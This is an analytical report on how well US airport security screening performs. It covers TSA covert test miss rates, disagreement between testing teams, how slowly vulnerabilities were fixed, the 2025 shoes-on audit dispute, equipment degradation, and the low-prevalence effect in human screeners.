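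The leaked failure rate fell from 96% to 80%, but the TSA may have improved by more than 16 points or not at all. Nobody has published the number of attempts in 2017 or said whether the two sets of tests were equally hard, and the source's phrase "in the ballpark" suggests that 80% was a rough figure.

### Were the testers "super terrorists"?

In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told a House hearing that the red team members were "super terrorists". He said they knew the agency's protocols exactly and could design and conceal items in ways that even the best terrorists could not. Fishel and colleagues repeated the remark in their article on the 67 failures. If it applied to those tests, the miss rate would reflect testers more capable than almost any real attacker.

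Pistole was talking about a different team, two years before the audit. Roth's testers were auditors from his own office, and he told Congress that it "would be misleading to minimize the rigor of our testing". The GAO's investigators in 2007 had also relied on public information, so testers evidently do not need inside knowledge to produce a high miss rate. In the June 2002 tests, screeners missed about a quarter of the dummy weapons even though the testers apparently tried not to make them hard to find.

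I would not go so far as to treat the auditors as ordinary members of the public, though.

The auditors' office had years of experience with covert tests, and someone chose the items and methods. The auditors also knew that getting caught would lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, whereas a real attacker may be frightened and behave suspiciously. They did not have to obtain a working bomb either. An auditor without special training fairly represents what an attacker knows about the checkpoint, but not everything else an attack requires.

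### Machine, officer or procedure

A miss rate for the whole checkpoint does not reveal which part failed. In a simplified checkpoint, officers find a threat only if the machine alarms and they then resolve the alarm correctly:

probability of detection = (chance that the machine alarms) × (chance that officers find the item after an alarm)

A checkpoint detects 4.5% of threats if the machine alarms on 90% of them and officers find the item after 5% of those alarms. It also detects 4.5% if the machine alarms on 5% of threats and officers find the item after 90% of those alarms. Either case would fit the leaked 2015 result, but the first checkpoint needs better searches and the second needs a better machine.

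The one public example of the first kind is a leaked 2015 test in which a metal detector alarmed and officers stopped the tester, but did not find the fake bomb when they patted him down. For the audit as a whole, Roth listed failures in the technology and the TSA's procedures, as well as human error, and added that "layers of security" were "simply missing". He did not say how many misses each caused. The 2017 summary lists the same three causes, also without a breakdown, and the 2007 investigation points mainly to procedures.

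The certified body scanners may have caused some of the 67 misses, since Roth put technology on his list, but 96% can't be taken as the scanners' own miss rate. For checked bags, the 2014 audit found that the TSA had no process for identifying why equipment failed a covert test, and no independent means of checking whether the explosives detection systems at airports still met their detection standard. Without that check, nobody could tell whether a miss came from a machine that had deteriorated since certification or from a threat that the standard had never covered.

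### Do high miss rates matter if attackers are rare?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, have long argued that governments should judge aviation security by its costs and benefits. They reason that a high miss rate is less alarming than it looks, because very few people try to bomb airliners and the risk of getting caught deters some of those who might. An attacker must also build a working bomb without attracting police attention and set it off among passengers who may intervene. A better checkpoint would prevent only the rare attack that would have overcome all the other obstacles.

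An example with invented numbers shows how much the first of these claims matters. Suppose half of all bombs that reach an aircraft destroy it. With one attempt every 20 years and a miss rate of 95%, terrorists would destroy an aircraft about once in 42 years. Cutting the miss rate to 50% would reduce that to once in 80 years, and a government could reasonably ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. With one attempt a year, the same improvement would prevent the loss of more than two aircraft a decade.

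History gives the argument some support. Between September 2001 and the 2015 audit, no terrorist bomb destroyed an airliner that had taken off from a US airport, although every leaked or official test suggested that checkpoints missed many threats. If capable attackers had been common, some would presumably have got through.

Roth, by contrast, told Congress that the TSA must catch every real attack, while a terrorist "only needs to get it right once". He also doubted that other layers could make up for a weak checkpoint. Intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001. Later that year, French police questioned Richard Reid, but he still boarded a flight to Miami with a bomb in his shoes. Passengers and crew stopped him. Mueller and Stewart could count Reid as a success for the later layers, but neither the checkpoint nor the fear of arrest had kept him off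 the plane.

Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe about the checkpoint. Clark Kent Ervin, a former Inspector General of Homeland Security, warned after the 2007 leak that such failure rates could encourage terrorists to try. An attacker who took the 2015 figure at face value would expect to get through about 22 times for every time he was caught. By the earlier calculation, the checkpoint would deter him only if he thought capture was more than 22 times as bad as success was good. But attackers may doubt the figure or their ability to match the testers, and then a poor checkpoint can deter more of them than its failure rate would imply.

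The shortage of attackers is uncertain evidence, since screening may be part of the reason for it. The shortage could also end much faster than airports can acquire new detection technology.

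## How reliable are covert tests, and are their findings acted on?

In 2017 and early 2018, local TSA staff and teams from TSA headquarters ran the same covert test scenarios at US airports. The local staff recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams did. The GAO published the comparison in April 2019, and it is the best public evidence of how much a covert test's results depend on who runs it.

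### Airport staff against headquarters staff

Two TSA offices ran covert tests at the time. Security Operations used both the airport and headquarters teams to check whether officers followed the screening procedures. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including in the machines and the procedures themselves.

| | Airport teams | Headquarters teams | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
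| Purpose | Test officers against the procedures | Check the airport teams' results | Find weaknesses of any kind |
| Testers | Local TSA staff and local recruits | About 30 TSA staff with no ties to the airport | Inspection's own testers |
| Airports | Their own and smaller ones nearby | Mostly larger ones | A random choice within size categories |

Security Operations gave the airport teams a new set of scenarios every six months. The headquarters teams repeated three of them each quarter. Managers reasoned that the two groups should get similar detection rates nationally, so a large difference would mean something was wrong with the local tests.

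The GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. It compared the two groups of testers over three six-month periods and three routes: on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag and in a checked bag. In every period, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates on both checkpoint routes, and the difference exceeded the TSA's limit. For checked bags, the difference stayed within the limit throughout. The detection rates and the limit are secret, so the public cannot tell how large the gap at checkpoints was. TSA officials said that it had generally narrowed by early 2018.

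With this many tests, sampling error is a minor problem. If 4,000 tests covered one route and officers detected half of the items, the 95% confidence interval would be only about 1.5 percentage points either side. But a large sample can't correct for officers who know that they are being tested. Suppose that officers normally detect 50% of threats, that they detect 95% when they recognise a test, and that they recognise 40% of tests. (These figures are invented.) The recorded detection rate would be

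0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%

and a million more tests would still give 68%.

The comparison was not controlled, however, and two other differences could have widened the gap even if the local tests were perfectly secret. First, the GAO included local results from all airports, including small ones that the headquarters teams generally did not visit. If officers at small airports perform better, part of the gap reflects a real difference in screening. The TSA's own method avoided this problem by using only the roughly 120 airports that had both kinds of test. Second, the headquarters testers had more training, so they may have been better at the job.

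### How officers recognise a test

The GAO saw signs that local tests were not secret. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them, and staff said this was routine. At another, an officer said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

These observations are suggestive but few. The auditors watched only three local tests, all at one airport, and the remark about the bag came from a single officer. Officers passed all three local tests, but the auditors saw numerous failures in the 19 headquarters tests they watched.

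The test items varied too. Headquarters supplied kits with some of the materials, including an explosive simulant, but about 80 local teams had to obtain the rest themselves. TSA officials said that how a team built an item and packed the bag could make the item easier or harder to find. These differences make airports difficult to compare, but they would raise the national detection rate only if local teams tended to make items that were easier to find than those the headquarters teams made, and the GAO did not establish that.

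The GAO also did not explain why the results for checked bags agreed. One likely reason is that software makes the first decision on those bags, and officers usually don't see the owner. If this is right, secrecy matters most where detection depends on people.

Local testers had little incentive to make their tests harder. The TSA reported the airport teams' detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of officers' performance, so realistic tests would have made the agency look worse. In 2018 the TSA began to judge airport security directors partly on whether local test results matched those from headquarters. This rewards honest local testing, but a director could also make the results match by warning officers before a headquarters team arrived. The GAO did not report that anyone had done so.

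An earlier TSA programme had the same problem. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that airport staff had been running, and officers did worse. The GAO reported in 2016 that this study had led the TSA to think its previous results probably overstated performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping tests secret. The TSA then issued new guidance, telling airports to vary test times and not to recruit testers from the airport under test. The gap that the GAO measured in 2017 and 2018 arose under this guidance.

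Secrecy can also fail at headquarters. A TSA message to airports described the Homeland Security Inspector General's covert testers and their methods, according to a Defense Daily report on the Inspector General's 2009 investigation of the message. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but never told the Inspector General that the message had compromised the tests.

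Agreement between independent testers is better evidence than a large number of tests by one group. The 2015 audit had a leaked miss rate of 96%. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Inspector General John Roth later told a House subcommittee that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results. This makes it less likely that the auditors' result was due to chance or one team's unusual skill. But the two groups may have used similar methods, in which case both would have found the same weakness and missed the same other weaknesses.

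### Inspection's new design

Inspection's tests also had problems before 2016. Some testers kept returning to the same airports, where officers could learn to recognise them, and the results could not support conclusions about airports Inspection had not visited. Inspection recruited specialists in statistics and engineering and redesigned the tests.

The specialists now calculate how many airports a scenario needs and choose them at random within the relevant size categories. Headquarters staff build every test item and conceal it the same way each time. Each tester has a detailed story about the purpose of the trip. Inspection tells the airport's security director only immediately before the test, tests several checkpoints simultaneously and leaves after the first round. Its managers told the GAO that once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, nothing reliably stops the news from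 reaching the others. Testers must also wait a set period before returning to an airport.

Inspection decides before testing which results it will exclude, such as those from officers who have previously been tested with the same item. Fixing the rules in advance matters because almost any failure has some unusual feature that could be used to excuse it. If officers detected 40 items out of 100 and an analyst then found reasons to exclude 20 of the misses, the detection rate would rise from 40% to 50%.

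Inspection must also report a confidence interval for every detection rate. In one scenario from fiscal year 2016, testers made 280 attempts at larger airports. If officers had detected half of the items, the 95% interval would have extended about six percentage points either side of 50%, or somewhat further if attempts at the same airport tended to have the same outcome.

This design is slow. Inspection ran six checkpoint and baggage scenarios over fiscal years 2016 and 2017, while Security Operations planned 30 for 2017 alone. When the GAO did its review, Inspection had finished analysing only two of the six. It completed those two reports in July 2018, at least nine months after the tests. The GAO judged that both generally met good standards of analysis.

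Choosing airports at random lets Inspection draw conclusions about airports it didn't test, but drawing conclusions about other attacks requires choosing the right scenarios.

### Which attacks the TSA tested

Each year the TSA scores possible attacks on transport by how likely they are, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. Its 2016 assessment included 20 attacks through the expedited lanes, which give lighter screening to passengers the TSA considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 covert test scenarios that the TSA's Security Operations office selected for the following year used those lanes. The GAO also found that the items the office used in its checkpoint tests did not reflect the threats in the assessment. One scenario in 30 looks low, but it is hard to say how many should have used the expedited lanes because the total number of checkpoint attacks in the assessment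 is secret.

Officials in Security Operations said they chose scenarios mainly by professional judgement. They considered earlier test results, news reports and requests from TSA leaders, but did not use the agency's formal risk assessments, consult intelligence agencies or review classified information. They explained that their tests were meant to cover the full range of screening procedures.

That is a reasonable aim for training, because an officer should be able to do a proper pat-down whatever terrorists are currently planning. But the TSA also used the results to tell the budget office how often officers detect threats, and that rate depends on the mix of scenarios tested. Security Operations had chosen the scenarios to exercise the procedures rather than to match what attackers were likely to do.

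Inspection used current intelligence and risk assessments, and tested only attacks that would kill people if real. However, its officials said they would generally not spend their limited resources on a weakness they already understood well. This helps them find new problems, but a good result from Inspection does not show that anyone has fixed the old ones.

### From a finding to a repair

The TSA has long struggled to use its covert test results. In 2008, the GAO reported that the agency lacked a process for using them to strengthen security. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the GAO found in 2016 that the TSA neither required airports to carry out the national recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they did.

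The TSA set up its Security Vulnerability Management Process in 2015, after an internal review found that nobody clearly knew which weaknesses were still open. Inspection had found problems but had no authority to make other offices help with them. Under the new process, a policy office passes each weakness to one of two groups drawn from across the agency. The group finds an "owner", the office that will develop and lead the repair. It closes the case when it judges that the TSA is willing to accept the remaining risk. Inspection sometimes covertly tests the repair, but only after the case has closed.

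By September 2018, Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities. The GAO described where they stood:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed after the responsible office changed its policy | 1 |
| Owner assigned, repair in progress | 3 |
| Owner assigned, no repair in progress | 2 |
| No owner until September 2018 | 3 |

According to the GAO's summary, the process had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses, because the only closure, two years after submission, resulted from an office's own policy change. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Only three of the nine directly concerned checkpoint or checked-baggage screening, so the figures are better evidence of how the TSA handled weaknesses in general than of how it handled detection failures.

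TSA officials said that some fixes needed new technology and cooperation among several offices, and that changes in leadership and staff had delayed others. They added that Inspection helps offices introduce temporary measures while they work on a permanent fix. The GAO accepted that complex fixes take time, but it found that the process had no deadlines and no procedure for escalating stalled cases. Three vulnerabilities had gone four, five and seven months before anyone even took responsibility for them.

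The TSA acted faster when it could change a procedure or a training course. In early 2016, Security Operations analysed covert test results from several teams, including the Inspector General's, and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects in carry-on bags. The TSA tested new procedures that gave officers clearer images. Detection improved in the trial, and by September 2018 officers were using the procedures nationwide. HSToday reported on another GAO review, which found that between May 2015 and June 2019 the TSA had used covert tests and reports on emerging threats to identify 62 risks that might call for new training. The TSA changed its training in response to 56 of them.

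Changing a training course doesn't prove that detection improved, though. The 2014 audit of checked baggage had found no improvement despite the TSA's spending on training. Training also can't correct a poor procedure or a machine that misses the threat. By law, an officer who fails a covert test must complete remedial training before doing that task again. The system that Security Operations used from 2016 required testers to attribute each failure to the officer lacking knowledge, lacking skill or not giving the task enough importance. These categories don't cover failures in which the officer did exactly what the procedure required.

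Testers also struggled to apply the categories. Those the GAO watched said they assigned one particular cause by default after ruling out the other two. The same cause dominated the 2017 national data, which may therefore reflect testers' habits more than the reasons officers failed.

### What the TSA has changed since 2019

The GAO made nine recommendations in 2019 and now lists all nine as closed and implemented. The TSA reviewed its own data and concluded that neither the airport teams' results nor the headquarters teams' results were reliable enough for national analysis. The difference between the two groups' results is still evidence that who ran the tests mattered, but the lower figure was not necessarily correct.

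The TSA stopped using headquarters tests to check local ones in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced a replacement called Index Testing, whose design resembles Inspection's. Specially trained teams use standardised items at a sample of airports chosen so that the results apply nationally. They repeat the tests so that the TSA can track detection rates over time. The TSA also revised its definitions of the causes of failure and gave testers a preset list of causes linked to the procedure they are testing.

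The vulnerability process now has deadlines. Within 60 days of receiving a vulnerability, the committee in charge must name an owner and plan the repair. Each case has a senior sponsor, and the TSA reviews its progress every quarter. If the owner misses a milestone, the case goes to a group that includes the head of the agency.

These changes address the faults the GAO identified in the process. The GAO closed its recommendations because the TSA had introduced the new rules and tests. The closures do not show that officers now detect more threats or that the nine original vulnerabilities are gone. Index Testing results could help show whether detection has improved, but the TSA does not publish them.

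Closing a recommendation can also take years. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), the TSA agreed with all five recommendations from the 2014 baggage audit and had completed four by June 2019. A House bill in the Congressional Record (2019) would go further than the TSA's internal rules by requiring the agency to give Congress a repair date for each vulnerability or state that a full repair was impossible. The agency would also have to report the results of any covert tests done after the repair, which are the most direct evidence that it worked.

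### The shoes-on audit of 2025

The deadlines from 2019 apply only inside the TSA. In 2025 a dispute arose over a restriction imposed by its parent department.

On 8 July 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule that most passengers had to take off their shoes at checkpoints. The rule dated from 2006 and responded to Richard Reid's attempted bombing. The department said the change would shorten waits and make travel more pleasant. It argued that better technology and several layers of security would maintain the standard of protection.

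Inspector General Joseph Cuffari's staff were running covert tests at checkpoints. On 26 August he sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a notice of a finding that needed swift action, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. The audit is classified, but press reports say it found that the new policy had created a vulnerability because the body scanners could not make up for the loss of the old rule. The reports differ on how many scanners were affected. Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy* quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said "some", whereas IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* says "many".

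If these reports are right, the vulnerability appeared without any change to the machines. A scanner that met its detection standard on 7 July still met it on 8 July, but the procedure around it had changed, and so had the threats it had to detect on its own. Certifying the machine doesn't reveal this kind of vulnerability, but a covert test of the whole checkpoint can.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in March 2026, describes what happened next, drawing on correspondence that House committee staff had received. On 18 September 2025, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people. They were three members of Congress, two of the Inspector General's staff, seven department employees and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Nobody else could see the finding without Noem's written permission. According to CBS, the list did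 not include the TSA's leaders, who would have to make any fix.

Cuffari issued his final report on 1 November. The department had not commented on the draft. It then had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether it agreed with the recommendations and what it would do about them. It missed the deadline. Cuffari wrote in December, February and March to ask for a reply. In February he told the TSA that his office had been "unable to substantively engage" with the agency since 18 September, and he asked Noem to lift the restriction, but according to his letters she did not.

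On 27 February the Wall Street Journal reported the finding. The same day, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, demanded that the Inspector General be allowed to brief the committee and that the TSA explain whether it had closed the gap (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security* (2026)).

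The department and the TSA called the report misleading. Their spokespeople said the TSA had taken all the recommended steps, and that the decision on shoes was based on careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations. They also cited more than 1,000 red team tests as evidence that the policy had not made airports less safe. Noem told Congress under oath that the department had implemented all the recommendations. On 4 March, Cuffari wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, the TSA's acting head, that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

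Both statements could be true, since the TSA might have repaired the fault without sending the Inspector General any documents. In that case, nobody independent had checked the repair. An outsider can't tell whether the 1,000 tests contradict the audit without knowing how many involved shoes, who ran them and how often officers found the item. If 990 of them had tested something else, only ten would be relevant, and even if officers had found the item in all ten, that would be compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

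It is also unclear how far the restriction kept the finding from the TSA. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois wrote to McNeill on 3 April that McNeill had testified to reading the final report in November 2025 and agreeing with its findings. If so, at least one TSA leader knew about the problem two months before the deadline, and the restriction alone does not explain the missing reply. The restriction could still have slowed the repair, because an acting administrator needs engineers, trainers and airport directors to act on a report, and Noem's memorandum required written permission before anyone could share the restricted finding with them.

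The shoes audit was one of several disputes between Cuffari and the department. In a letter of 2 March, he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office (attached to a letter from Senator Gary Peters, Peters 2026). The 11 cases he listed concern access to records and classified programmes, and do not include this audit. His letter also explains that, by law, the secretary may limit an inspector general's access to information, or stop an audit, to protect national security. But she must give her reasons in writing, and the inspector general must then notify the President and Congress. Cuffari said that no secretary had ever sent him written reasons of this kind. Restricting who can read a finding is a different power, and its use in the shoes audit delayed oversight without requiring the same explanation to Congress.

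President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on 5 March, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. In her April letter, Duckworth demanded that the TSA withdraw the shoes-on policy until it had made the necessary changes and the Inspector General had tested them. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* called this the first direct demand from a lawmaker to reverse the policy. At that point, nine months after the change, the policy was still in force and the department had not sent its formal reply.

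### Who needs to know

There is a good case for keeping covert test results secret. Attackers could learn from a detailed report which methods work, and use them long before the TSA could buy new machines or retrain tens of thousands of officers. Even a miss rate alone could encourage an attack. Officials also have reason to limit how many people know the results, since covert test results reached the press in 2002, 2006, 2007, 2015 and 2017.

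Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works as intended. Outsiders can't check the TSA's claims about its own performance, as the dispute over the 1,000 tests shows. An agency that can keep its failures secret is also under less pressure to correct them. In 2015 Roth told Congress he hoped the days of the TSA "simply ignoring the findings" of auditors were ending (DHS Office of Inspector General (2015)).

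In earlier audits, officials withheld the details from the public but shared them with the people who had to act on them. International Airport Review reported that members of the House committee received a classified briefing after the 2017 checkpoint audit, and that the TSA publicly agreed with the findings and said it would carry out the recommendations. According to HSToday, an audit of checked baggage was handled similarly. The Inspector General published a short summary without results, kept the three recommendations secret and reported that the TSA had agreed to all of them. The public learned that weaknesses existed and that the TSA had accepted responsibility for them, but not how to exploit them.

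The TSA's routine tests show that even classified results can circulate quite widely among those who need them. By 2018, headquarters was sending its 77 airport security directors a classified spreadsheet of covert test results every month, along with the latest contents of the national database, and discussing the results with them in classified conference calls. All ten directors the GAO interviewed said the information was useful.

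Keeping a covert test's finding secret mainly gives the TSA time to repair the weakness. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering it. If the repair takes two months, the chance that attackers find the weakness first is about 4%. If it takes seven months, the chance is about 13%, and it keeps rising until someone makes the repair. Withholding the finding from the people who would make the repair delays it, which works against the purpose of secrecy.

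The restriction to 13 people also failed to prevent a leak. By the end of February 2026, a newspaper had described the reported weakness, and the Inspector General was still waiting for evidence that the TSA had fixed it.

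## Why do certified detectors miss threats at the airport?

Covert tests seldom show which part of a checkpoint failed, but other audits and experiments give more detail. Machines deteriorate, airports differ from laboratories, and officers miss things they rarely see or clear alarms they should have investigated.

### Machines that decline

After the 2015 covert tests, Homeland Security and the TSA set up a "tiger team" to deal with the weaknesses. In 2015 and 2016 the department took trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from several airports back to the Transportation Security Laboratory. The laboratory tested units from every manufacturer, using real explosives for the trace detectors and various liquids and containers for the scanners.

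The GAO reported in 2019 that some units of both types no longer met their requirements. They detected certain explosives too rarely, had a false alarm rate that did not meet the requirement, or both. One trace detector's probability of detection was much lower than required. The GAO did not publish how many units were tested or how many failed, so the results show that the performance of certified machines can decline, but not how often.

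TSA officials said that the units had not received adequate maintenance and that the agency had since introduced better controls. The GAO pointed out that the TSA could not know whether the controls worked, because it did not test machines after installing them.

An earlier audit makes the officials' explanation plausible. In *The Transportation Security Administration Does Not Properly Manage Its Airport Screening Equipment* (2015), the department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviewed maintenance at nine airports and found that TSA staff did the simple daily and weekly tasks, while contractors' technicians did the rest. The technicians were also supposed to check the TSA's work, but staff at seven of the airports had no documents showing that these checks took place. At six of the nine, staff did not know the technicians' schedule or whether they had kept to it.

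The TSA relied on the contractors' own reports of their maintenance work. It paid another company to analyse these reports, but never gave that company the maintenance schedules to check them against. The contracts had no penalties for skipping preventive maintenance, and one contractor said that it made up for missed work the following month. The auditors showed how a machine could go without maintenance without anyone noticing, but they did not measure how well the machines detected threats.

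### Calibration and verification

Officers calibrate the machines regularly, in many cases daily, but this did not reveal the decline. For an explosives detection system, an officer runs a test kit containing items of various densities through the machine and checks that the monitor displays it correctly. Identifying these items shows only that the machine works at a basic level.

Verification would test whether the machine still meets its detection standard, which is a much harder test than calibration. A machine could correctly measure the items in a simple kit but be worse at detecting an explosive in a packed suitcase than it was when certified. The GAO therefore concluded that a machine can pass calibration even after its detection has deteriorated.

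The most direct way to verify detectors would be to test them with real explosives, but TSA officials and government scientists told the GAO that this was not feasible at airports. Staff can send a small trace detector to a laboratory fairly easily, but moving a body scanner or another large installed machine is much harder. The TSA also says it cannot use simulants for these tests, although the National Research Council's 1998 plan for lifetime testing relied on them.

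Instead, the TSA measures components of what it calls the detection chain. For CT scanners, it can measure image quality, for which there is a national standard. If a scanner's images are as good as they were at certification, its software should have the same information to work with. But someone first has to establish how good the images must be for the scanner to detect what it should.

The TSA skipped this step when it tried out CT scanners for small air cargo parcels in 2020. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* found that the trial could not ensure that the scanner met detection requirements. The TSA had used a manufacturer's test kit to compare the scanner's images in the field with those from earlier laboratory tests on live explosives. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* reported that the agency had not independently validated the kit for this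 purpose. The TSA said it didn't need to because the Transportation Security Laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but laboratory officials said they did not certify test kits.

In 2019 the GAO recommended that the TSA develop a process for checking detection performance after deployment, and then carry it out. The TSA has done the first part. It issued a policy in 2020 and strengthened it in December 2023, and should now review each technology every two to three years. Programme managers can choose a different interval if they justify it and get approval.

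The GAO still lists the second recommendation as only partially addressed. Ten years after the laboratory found machines whose performance was declining, the TSA has not shown the GAO that it can reliably find such machines itself. By October 2023 the TSA had completed several reviews and applied the image-quality standard to its checked-baggage scanners. The GAO called this notable progress, but it doubted that the TSA was collecting enough data and found no specific plans for testing how well body scanners and CT systems detect threats. In February 2026 the TSA said it now had plans for both and would share the results.

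### Different bags and busier lanes

The Transportation Security Laboratory does some testing of machines already in use. Its director, Christopher Smith, explained in AFCEA's *Advancing Passenger Safety* that a machine may have deteriorated, or that the "stream of commerce", the ordinary goods that pass through it, may have changed in a way that makes the machine work incorrectly.

An invented example shows how much the second reason could matter. Suppose 10% of checked bags contain a popular product that triggers a false alarm 60% of the time, and other bags trigger one 15% of the time. Overall, 19.5% of bags trigger a false alarm. If the share of bags containing the product doubles to 20%, the false alarm rate rises to 24%. At 1.4 million bags a day, officers would have 63,000 more alarms to resolve each day, although the machines and their software had not changed.

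Speed is another difference. From December 2019 the TSA installed 300 CT scanners at checkpoints. DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* (2021) found that they screened an average of 170 items an hour, below the required 200. The older X-ray machines could screen about 354. A checkpoint with 1,700 items an hour would need ten of the new scanners or five of the old machines.

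TSA officials knowingly accepted slower screening in return for better detection. The department determined that TSA would have to use the new scanners when fewer people were travelling, or run the old machines alongside them. When the old machines ran too, some bags still went through weaker detection, so the new scanner's certificate was not evidence of how well the checkpoint screened those bags.

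The department rejected the audit's conclusion that the scanners lacked required capabilities. It said the scanners had arrived running the latest detection software, with a more advanced version already loaded, which the TSA switched on after favourable tests. The auditors replied that the department's own test office should have assessed the upgrade first.

Inspector General Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, cited a 2013 audit which found that the TSA had spent about $150 million on body scanners but was still screening most passengers with metal detectors. The agency had also planned to cut 1,441 full-time screeners in one year's budget and 1,666 in the next, because it expected lighter checks on low-risk passengers to save time. By the summer of 2016, according to Roth, it had fewer screeners and more passengers than ever. A rushed officer has less time to resolve each alarm, but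 none of these audits measured whether long queues made officers miss more threats.

### Why officers miss rare threats

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. In experiments, lowering only the prevalence can raise the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

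The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets were rare (1–30% of images) and when about half the images contained one. The analysis separated two possible causes of misses:

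- Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from harmless objects. It did not change reliably.
- The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target. It became much stricter when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations.

An officer's criterion works like a detector's alarm threshold. If it rose as much as the threshold did in the earlier example, from 50 to 60, the officer would miss over four times as many threats despite being no worse at recognising them. The officer would also raise fewer false alarms and, when nearly every bag is harmless, make fewer errors overall, which may be why people make this change without noticing.

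People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that searchers then look at fewer objects in each image.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much this affected novices and professionals, who in these studies were radiologists or airport screeners. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, by Hopkin, describes how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

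The effect also appears in real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday practice than in that session. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the result, but the session differed in other ways. For example, a mistake in it could not harm a patient.

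The size of the effect at a checkpoint is uncertain. The laboratory figures may be too high, because the effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and officers rarely learn whether they were right to clear a bag. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results. But the figures could also be too low, because the shift grew with the difference in prevalence, and real bombs are far rarer than the 2–5% prevalence used in most of the experiments. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items, though players have less at stake than officers.

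Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research team tried seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was showing people a burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each. This also increased false alarms.

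### Threat image projection

Many countries already require threat image projection, which makes threats seem less rare by inserting a picture of a gun, bomb or other threat into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the officer reports the threat, the system reveals that it was artificial. Airports use the results to train officers and monitor their work. In the United States, an officer whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

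If artificial threats make officers expect more threats, they might help officers find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with university students, who searched for the letter T among many Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. In some sessions the researchers mixed in 50 extra images, or "probes", that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms.

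In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, T and O. The more often the probes contained one of the letters, the more the students improved at finding it. When all the probes contained the same letter, the students did not improve at finding the other.

In a third experiment, the share of targets that students found rose from 68% to 76% with probes. Eye tracking suggested that they found more because they looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. They did not inspect more items before giving up or become more willing to call an item a target.

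At airports, projected threats may therefore help officers find real threats that look similar, but do little to help them find unfamiliar designs, which an adaptive attacker has good reason to use. However, letters are much simpler than suitcases, and an earlier experiment with guns and knives found a benefit even though the practice weapons differed from the ones people later had to find. The students also saw a probe in one in six images in the first experiment and one in four in the others, which might be too many for a busy checkpoint.

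A good projection score shows that an officer can spot the threats in the system's image library. Because those threats exist only on the screen, the score is not evidence that the scanner would have alarmed on a real explosive, or that the officer would have found it when searching the bag.

### How officers respond to automatic alarms

Automatic detection changes the officer's task from finding a threat to deciding whether to trust the machine. After many false alarms, officers may investigate new alarms less carefully, which is known as false-alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. They may also rely too much on the machine and stop properly checking bags that don't trigger an alarm.

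False alarms are so common in checked-bag screening that an officer who cleared every alarm without looking would almost never be wrong. Officers also get feedback when they open a bag and find nothing dangerous. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed, immediate feedback increased the shift in people's criterion by almost one standard deviation, although the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). If alarm resolution works the same way, each false alarm makes the officer more inclined to expect that the next one will be false too.

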